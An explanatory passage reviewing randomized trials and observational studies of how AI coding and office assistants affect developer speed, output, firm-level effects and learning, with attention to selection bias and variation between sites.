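The researchers estimated the effect with this model:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

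The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The model corrects for this.

The 16 developers resemble small sites with about 15 tasks each. Judging from the width of the interval, one developer's estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.32 on the log scale. A developer whom AI neither helped nor hurt could easily have appeared 27 percent faster or 38 percent slower. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence of an average slowdown in this group, but not of which developers gained and which lost.

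### The people, the code and the tools

These developers were unusually hard to help because they knew their projects extremely well, having worked on them for an average of five years. AI seemed to slow them most on the kinds of task they knew best, but it was sometimes very useful on unfamiliar ones. One developer thought it had saved three hours on a first attempt with a new tool.

The code was difficult for AI too. The projects were about ten years old on average, had more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Maintainers also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that older data would still work. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers with AI wrote a simple web server 56 percent faster, but that was a small program written from scratch.

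The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. In the recordings, they spent about 9 percent of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up AI output, and another 4 percent waiting for it. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus. By May 2026, according to METR (2026), AI agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. The 19 percent slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how current tools would affect even the same developers.

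All of these explanations are tentative. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found some evidence for five, but the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. For example, the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25 percent faster with AI, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had also used Cursor for more than 50 hours. Adding his tasks moved the estimated speedup for this group to about zero.

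It is also unclear how far the result extends to other groups of developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats the trial as one draw from many possible studies. A single study cannot show how much effects vary between studies, so the paper estimates that variation from collections of trials in medicine and economics. With the estimate from economics, the average effect across studies could plausibly range from a 55 percent reduction in time to a 193 percent increase. The estimated probability that the average effect is a slowdown is between 66 and 79 percent, depending on the assumptions.

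That range is so wide because of the borrowed variation, and nobody knows whether the effects of AI tools vary as much as the effects of drugs or economic policies. But a reader who applies the 19 percent to another firm assumes no variation at all, which is harder to defend. In the medical collection, the typical standard deviation of effects between studies (τ) was 0.22 on the log scale. If AI trials vary that much, effects in two settings would typically differ by √2 × 0.22 = 0.31. If one setting had a 19 percent slowdown, a second could easily have a 13 percent speed-up or a 62 percent slowdown.

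### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they thought the reduction had been 20 percent. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who were no more accurate and predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the difference AI made, even after weeks of using it.

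One possible reason is that working with AI felt easier. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling. Some said working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor. That may have been a reasonable choice if they preferred spending 70 fairly relaxed minutes on a task to spending 60 demanding ones.

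### The second trial, from August 2025

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a programming task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial included 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

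| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither estimate from the second trial is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the gap between returning and new developers could be chance. The change between the trials is harder to attribute to chance. If the estimates for the first trial and for the returning developers are independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by 31 percent, with an interval from about 5 to 50 percent. But the first trial's estimate includes six developers who didn't return, and the returning developers may have submitted different kinds of tasks in the second trial.

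### Why METR distrusts the second trial

The main problem was that an increasing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI (METR, 2026). These were probably the people who expected the most from AI. In the first trial, nobody had raised this concern during recruitment, though one developer said afterward that having to work without AI would discourage him from joining another study.

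In surveys, 30 to 50 percent of the developers who did join said they kept some tasks out of the trial so that they could be sure of using AI for them. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI. The other two take 2 hours with AI and 10 hours without.

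| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 20 | 4 | −80% |
| All ten | 36 | 20 | −44% |

If she submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will show no effect from AI, even though AI would cut her total time across all ten by 44 percent. METR's model weights tasks equally regardless of length, so its estimate would be a reduction of about 28 percent if she submitted all ten. Withholding tasks creates a kind of site selection bias, but in the opposite direction from the Opower case, where the sites that joined early had the larger effects.

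The size of the bias depends on how many tasks were withheld and how much AI would have helped with them. Pooling both groups in the second trial gives a reduction of about 6 percent. The next table shows what the average reduction would be under METR's equal weighting if AI had a larger effect on the withheld tasks.

| Time saved on withheld tasks | If 10% of tasks were withheld | If 30% were withheld |
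|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 12% |
| 50% | 12% | 22% |
| 80% | 19% | 41% |

Nobody knows which cell is closest to the truth. The 30 to 50 percent in METR's surveys is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, so the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it also thinks the missing developers were among the heaviest users of AI.

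Lower pay probably made both problems worse. A developer who would do without AI for $150 an hour may not do so for $50. The pay cut also makes the trials harder to compare, because some of the increase in refusals may have come from it rather than from better AI.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one developer finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI looks too short and the benefit of AI looks too small. In the first trial, developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it.

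Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer might give an agent a task, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes, then spend 10 minutes checking the result. If she reports 50 minutes, she overstates the time the task took her, but if she reports 10, she may leave out time she spent supervising the agent. This error could bias the estimated speed-up in either direction, whereas the missing developers and tasks almost certainly make it too small.

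METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. This seems right. METR inferred the increase partly from conversations with developers, whose impressions had been badly wrong in the first trial.

### Differences among developers and tasks

An analyst used METR's published data to look for signs that AI helped some tasks and people more than others. On tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, it cut the time by 12 percent, compared with 5 percent on other tasks. The developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25 percent. These differences fit METR's account of which tasks were missing. However, the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no confidence intervals.

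The reanalysis then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as the most favorable cases in the data. Under these assumptions, the overall estimate became a 20 percent reduction in time. Half is probably too high a share, but the assumed effects may be too low. AI saves 90 percent of the time on a task that takes 20 hours alone and 2 with AI, and developers were deliberately keeping tasks like that out of the trial, so the effect on them can't be estimated from the remaining data.

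### Perceived gains in 2026

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because respondents don't have to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI.

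Working three times as fast would cut the time for a task by 67 percent, far more than either group saved in the second trial. Some of the gap could be real, since the survey covered newer tools, different people and all of their work. But there are good reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents gave estimates of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

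METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for the usual overconfidence, or overcorrected. Their work may also give them fewer chances to benefit from AI.

The first trial's error shouldn't be subtracted from the survey answers. Developers in that trial overestimated the time AI saved by about 40 percentage points, but they were 16 people using early-2025 tools, and there is no reason to expect the same error among academics and founders a year later. The survey is better evidence of how opinion has changed. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This comparison still depends on respondents accurately remembering how useful the older tools were.

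### Time saved and value gained

Even an accurate measure of time saved can be misleading, because people choose different work once they have AI. METR distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could do the work she chose before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster she does the work she chooses now than she could have done the same work without AI. Uplift in value compares what the two sets of work are worth. Under certain assumptions,

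uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of her day is √(documents × code changes), so she does best by splitting her time evenly. Without AI she produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes, and with it she produces 4 of each.

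- Her old day's work now takes 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 67 percent.
- Her new day's work would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 200 percent.
- The value of her day rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4, an uplift of 124 percent.

The three measures are closer together when AI has a smaller effect. If a code change took one hour before AI and half an hour with it, the measures would be 33, 50 and 41 percent. A study's choice of measure therefore matters more as tools improve.

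The ranking assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. METR acknowledges that people act on what they believe about this, and its first trial showed how wrong those beliefs can be. A developer who shifts her time to tasks where AI only seems to help could produce less than before.

METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task." For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour. It would have taken her a week by hand, but she would never have spent that long on it, so she hasn't gained a week's worth of value.

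This affects estimates that start from the amount of code people produce. Epoch AI, a research group, asked AI models to estimate how long accepted code changes by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. By these estimates, in the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the days on which someone contributed contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

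Task substitution also affects how to interpret the withheld tasks. If a developer withholds a task that would take 20 hours alone and 2 with AI, the trial understates the time AI saves. But if she would never have done the task without AI, counting all 18 hours as a gain would overstate the value. METR's second trial probably gives a lower bound on the time saved across all of the developers' current tasks, but it is less clear that it does so for the value they gained.

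### Trials in which everyone has AI

METR considered several ways to fix the design. Paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit.

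METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot of the last idea. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

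Since everyone had an AI model, nobody had to refuse for fear of losing access to one. Counting only the time people spent actively working also reduces confusion over how to treat hours when an agent works alone. But the pilot measures the benefit of one model over another, not of AI over no AI. It also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and the speed-up could be very different on a task where the hard part is deciding what to build.

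From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a U.S. export-control directive left all customers without Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses this interruption to compare developers who had been using the model with developers who never had, by the share of their proposed code changes that projects accepted. It also follows developers who switched between other Claude models, and counts the changes accepted each week.

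Developers could not opt out of the suspension, which is an advantage over METR's second trial. But they had chosen whether to use Fable 5 before it, so the comparison assumes that acceptance rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. METR also measured a different outcome, the time developers spent on their work. A better model could halve the time spent on a change without making the project more likely to accept it, so the title's conclusion does not contradict the 1.8-times speed-up in the pilot.

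## AI assistants tested across firms

Firms that buy the same AI assistant get nearly identical software, but its effect may still vary considerably from firm to firm. Opower's letters were also nearly identical everywhere, yet the largest reduction in electricity use was about five times the smallest. METR's trials cannot test whether an assistant's effect varies between firms because they compared tasks within individual programmers, but other researchers have tested one assistant at several companies. Most of their trials used tools from 2022 to 2024, so the average effects are out of date, but the differences between companies are still informative.

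### GitHub Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes randomized trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials between September 2022 and December 2023. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested code as a programmer typed, whereas current agents can complete whole tasks.

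The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before adding it to the main code. The table shows the estimated increase for programmers who took up Copilot because their company offered it.

| Company | Programmers | Increase in pull requests | 95% confidence interval | Weight in pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
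| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27% | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 18% | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | 54% | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | 26% | 6% to 46% | 100% |

Microsoft's interval is the only one of the three company intervals that excludes zero.

The pooled figure weights each company by the precision of its estimate:

pooled effect = Σ(estimate / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

Here SE is the standard error. The manufacturer had the most programmers but the least weight, because everyone there had access to Copilot within about six weeks, which left little time to compare people with and without it. The pooled 26 percent is therefore mostly an estimate for Microsoft. Weighting the companies equally, as in the definition of β, gives 33 percent.

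Pooling also hides how little the trials show about differences between companies. The three estimates are compatible with no site effects and with very large ones. If Copilot had the same effect at all three companies, chance would produce estimates at least this close together about 27 percent of the time. If the true effects followed a bell curve with a τ of 20 percentage points, almost as large as the average effect, the estimates would be at least this close about 16 percent of the time.

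The effect of offering Copilot was much smaller than 26 percent. Before the control groups got access, the intention-to-treat effect was 4 percent at Microsoft and 9 percent at Accenture, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Microsoft announced the offer by email, and only 8.5 percent of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders several months later raised the share to 42.5 percent. Accenture provided training and asked managers to encourage their teams, and more than 60 percent signed up.

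How a company promotes a tool also affects who adopts it. Some Accenture programmers may have signed up to please a manager, while those at Microsoft may have expected to benefit. Cui and colleagues suggest this difference could help explain Microsoft's larger estimate. In that case, the estimates could differ even if Copilot would help the average programmer equally at both companies.

The amount of work in a pull request also differed between companies. Before the trials, programmers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft but only 0.13 at Accenture, where changes go into clients' live systems and pass through more checks. An increase of 27 percent at Microsoft is about one extra pull request per programmer each month, while an increase of 18 percent at Accenture is about one every ten months.

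Accenture had begun an earlier trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42 percent of the participants. Among those who remained, the estimated effect was a 39 percent fall in pull requests, but the standard error was 37 points and the data on who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this trial would lower the pooled effect to 21 percent. The two Accenture estimates differ by 57 points, more than the estimates for any two companies in the table, but chance could easily explain the gap.

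### Which workers gain most

Companies employ different mixes of people, so site effects can arise if AI helps some workers more than others. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant for customer-support agents who answered customers by chat. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their result as a 14 percent increase in issues resolved per hour. Less skilled agents gained more than highly skilled ones.

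The company introduced the assistant in stages and did not randomize the order. The comparison is therefore valid only if agents who got it early would otherwise have followed the same trend as those who got it later. If managers started with teams that were already improving, the comparison would overstate the benefit.

The Microsoft trial provides weak evidence of the same pattern. Pull requests rose by 39 percent among programmers with less time at the company and by 13 percent among the others, a difference that chance could explain. If these estimates are right, the average gain would be 34 percent at a company where 80 percent of programmers are relatively new, and 18 percent where only 20 percent are.

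Beginners do not always gain the most from AI assistants. In a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs by Otis and colleagues, an AI adviser improved business performance only among those who were already performing above the median. This may differ from the customer-support results because support agents handle many similar questions, while entrepreneurs have to judge which advice suits their business. The studies did not test this explanation.

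### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms

A much larger trial more closely resembles the welfare experiments in 59 offices. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which summarizes emails and meetings and drafts documents. The researchers randomly assigned access within each firm and tracked the workers' use of Microsoft's programs for up to six months.

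Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, and all were interested in adopting the tool early, which could make the average effect higher than at typical firms. But most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial, because anyone in it had only a 50 percent chance of getting a license. If those workers would have benefited most, leaving them out would make the estimate too low, in the same way as programmers withholding tasks from METR's second trial.

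Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half the weeks, the researchers estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. That estimate attributes the whole saving to these frequent users, so it is too high if people who used Copilot less often also saved time.

The size of the saving also depends on how researchers measure email time. The 11.7 hours are made up of sessions that can include gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails, so a worker who opens fewer emails may appear to save time that she was already spending on something else. The earlier report on the trial, which then covered 56 firms, counted only the time people spent reading emails and found that the offer saved 12 minutes a week out of 2.8 hours. Neither figure shows whether people produced more or better work,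 because the researchers could not see the content.

Average time in meetings hardly changed, but the effect seems to have differed between firms. In the earlier report, six firms had statistically significant increases, averaging 26 minutes a week per worker, and six had significant decreases, averaging 25 minutes. Chance alone would produce about three significant results among 56 firms. Both averages are probably exaggerated, because Dillon and colleagues grouped the firms by their results, which creates a winner's curse.

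Copilot could plausibly increase or decrease the time workers spend in meetings. Workers may skip a meeting if they can read a summary. But one customer started holding extra meetings so that Copilot could use the transcripts to draft documents that colleagues had previously taken turns writing. The number of meetings a firm held before the trial did not predict whether meeting time rose or fell.

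Firms also differed in how much their workers used Copilot. At the firm with the lowest use, the average worker with a license used it in 6.3 percent of weeks, compared with 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 26 percent of the variation in use between individuals, her earlier work habits about 12 percent, and her industry less than 5 percent. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management matter, but they had no data on either.

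Differences in uptake alone could create large site effects. Workers with a license used Copilot in 41 percent of weeks on average and saved 1.3 hours of email time. If the saving were proportional to use, it would be 0.2 hours at the firm with the lowest use (6.3 percent of weeks) and 2.4 hours at the firm with the highest (75 percent).

The researchers do not report τ for email time, but their standard error of 0.19 hours allows for differences between firms, so it gives a rough upper limit. If every firm had equal weight, the firms' estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 × √66 = 1.5 hours. Some of that variation is chance, so τ is probably smaller, but it could still be close to the average effect of 1.3 hours.

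### From written code to released software

Speeding up intermediate steps such as pull requests and email does not guarantee more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from one year earlier, because many people in a current control group would be using AI privately.

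The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work independently.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

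Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

A simplified version of their model has two equally important inputs, code and review, both equal to 1 before AI:

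output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³]^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent when AI doubles the amount of code and by 26 percent when AI multiplies it by ten. Adding even more code would barely raise output further.

Some of the decline between stages may occur simply because AI agents tend to write longer code, so 17 times as many lines does not mean 17 times as much useful work. The release estimates also leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI, so they miss people whom AI helped to release software for the first time.

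Adoption was not random either, and people may try a new tool just as they begin a burst of work. To check this, the researchers looked at Docker, a programming tool without AI. Programmers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run, while those who adopted agents that work alongside a programmer made 109 percent more. Bursts of work therefore probably explain only a small part of the increase with agents.

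The effect on releases is less certain. It was 29 percent for users of Claude Code, but close to zero for users of two other agents. The difference could be due to the tools or the people who chose them. The researchers also found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Either many of the extra apps were not very good or users had not found them yet.

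### A company that ordered output to double

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

It is unclear how much of this doubling AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and was 46 percent higher at the level of use reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, and could reflect better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. Two other methods, which compare adopters only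 with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Those methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is good evidence that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It is weaker evidence that they did more useful work, because AI tends to write a lot of code.

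Even within this one company, the gain depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the estimated gain was 12 percent and not distinguishable from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers working on old, complex projects. The gains were similar for junior and senior engineers, so the larger gains for newer staff in the early Copilot trial may not apply to later tools.

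Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 percent.

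Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not obviously collapse. But He and colleagues had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. They consider the company a favorable case because it did not limit AI spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A firm with a tighter budget and older code would probably gain less.

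### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, examined whether AI chatbots had changed earnings or recorded hours, as large gains in output eventually might. They found no significant effect in any of the Danish occupations they studied and ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. Time savings averaged only 3 percent, and little of that reached wages.

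A later version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* extends the result to two years and rules out effects above 2 percent. The same holds for intensive users and for workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. The most recent update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly records through December 2024.

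These results are strong evidence against large early effects on pay, but weaker evidence about productivity. If AI saved 3 percent of working time and workers received a quarter of the benefit as wages, earnings would rise by 0.75 percent, too little for the study to rule out. The records also end before coding agents became widespread, so they provide little evidence about the tools firms use now.

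### Whether identical software has identical effects

The argument for small site effects is strongest for tasks that people do alone. In the earlier Microsoft 365 Copilot report, the offer reduced the time spent reading email in every industry group, by between 7 and 14 minutes a week. Workers can change how they read email without asking anyone. Changing meetings requires agreement with colleagues, and the effects on meetings went in both directions.

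The argument is much weaker for a firm's final output. Suppose two firms each write 100 code changes a week, and AI doubles this to 200. The first can review only 120 changes a week, so its output rises by 20 percent. The second can review 300, so its output doubles. The second firm gains five times as much as the first, even though the software and its effect on individual programmers are the same.

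Some of these differences may shrink. Uptake will matter less once nearly everyone uses AI, and He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70 percent of developers reported using it daily. Automated review could also remove the bottleneck, if it catches enough mistakes for firms to rely on it. But firms will probably differ in how much they trust it, and a bank has more to lose from a faulty change than a game company does.

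## What people can do after the AI is taken away

The company trials measured output while people had the AI, so they provide little evidence about what those people could do without it. That matters to a school that bans AI from exams or a hospital whose software might fail. AI effects can shrink over time, as preschool effects do. This can happen for four reasons, only some of which resemble fade-out in education.

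### Four ways an AI effect can shrink

People may keep little skill after they lose access to the AI. This is the closest parallel to fade-out in education, but most AI trials compare a score with the tool to a score without it, while preschool researchers test children on their own when the program ends and again a year later. Suppose a student scores 80 with a chatbot, 52 without it an hour later, and 50 without it the next year, while a similar student who never had a chatbot scores 50 each time. The effect first falls from 30 points to 2 because the student no longer has the tool. Only the later fall from 2 to 0 is fade-out in the preschool sense, and researchers need at least two tests without AI to detect it.

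People may also stop using a tool once the novelty passes. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) studied an AI fitness tool for one month, during which the number of participants still engaged fell from 31 to 15. Disengagement like this shrinks the treatment contrast while the program is still running, so it resembles poor attendance more than forgetting what was learned.

The control group may also get AI, as it did within about six weeks at the electronics manufacturer that tested Copilot. This partly resembles the way control children catch up by learning after a preschool program ends, except that a worker who receives a chatbot license can catch up without learning anything.

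Finally, newer models can make a result obsolete. This does not resemble fade-out in education, because nothing about the original participants has changed.

A tool that people use continuously can be useful without improving what they can do alone, just as glasses help people see without improving their eyesight. Suppose a support agent resolves 2.0 chats an hour before she gets an AI assistant and 2.3 with it, but relying on it reduces her unaided rate to 1.9. She would resolve fewer chats overall than before only if the assistant were unavailable for more than three-quarters of her working hours. Losing skill matters more for a student who will take the exam alone, or for anyone who needs the skill to notice the AI's mistakes.

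### Mathematics practice in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in fall 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced problems and then took an exam without any help. Some classrooms practiced with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version whose instructions were written with teachers' input and meant to protect learning. The control classrooms had only their notes and textbook.

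During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and students with the tutoring version scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the tutoring group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch." In surveys, students did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report.

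The exam loss is less certain than the practice gains. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data with methods suited to a small number of classrooms. The table shows the effects in points out of 100, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Group | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | +13.7 (4.6 to 22.8) | −5.4 (−12.4 to 1.5) |
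| Tutoring version | +36.1 (27.5 to 44.7) | −0.4 (−4.2 to 3.3) |

The data contain 2,848 student sessions but only 44 classrooms, and students in the same classroom share a teacher and much else. Six of the 13 plain-chatbot classrooms had teachers with no classroom in another group, which makes it harder to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. After the correction, the exam loss is no longer statistically significant. It also shrinks to 2 points if the model does not adjust for teachers. A loss is still more likely than a gain, but people usually put too much confidence in the 17 percent figure.

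The result for the tutoring version is more certain. That version raised practice scores by 36 points, but the data make an exam gain of even 4 points unlikely. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have badly overestimated how much its students had learned.

Students took the exam only minutes after practicing, on problems paired with the practice problems, so the trial cannot show whether any effect faded later. A lower exam score would mean that students learned less from practice, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

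### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

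The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 SD. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the group without AI. The largest gap was in debugging. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably helped them learn.

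AI did not save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
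|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

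The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about as high as the control group, and the other 12 averaged 33 percent. The 86 percent comes from two people. Nobody randomly assigned these habits, so the scores don't show that AI does no harm if people ask it to explain things. Programmers who cared about understanding Trio may have asked more questions and might have done well anyway.

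The estimate of the overall loss may also be too large. With 26 people in each group, only a difference of about 0.56 SD or more would have been statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect a modest effect only when chance exaggerates it. A pilot with 20 people had found a loss of 1.7 SD. In a larger experiment with 585 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had practiced with AI solved 71 percent of problems after it was taken away, compared with 77 percent in the control group, a loss of 0.20 SD.

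Keeping the control group from using AI was difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 percent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

Access to AI can also improve what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. The students with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Because both tests were unaided, this decline is fade-out in the same sense as in preschool studies. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This matches the pattern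 among the programmers, and the evidence has the same weakness, because the students chose how to use the AI.

Students may have done better partly because AI let them spend more time reading and searching for information, and less time writing. The test was about the topic, so the work AI took over mattered less for their scores. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, AI could take over the work that taught people how to use the software library.

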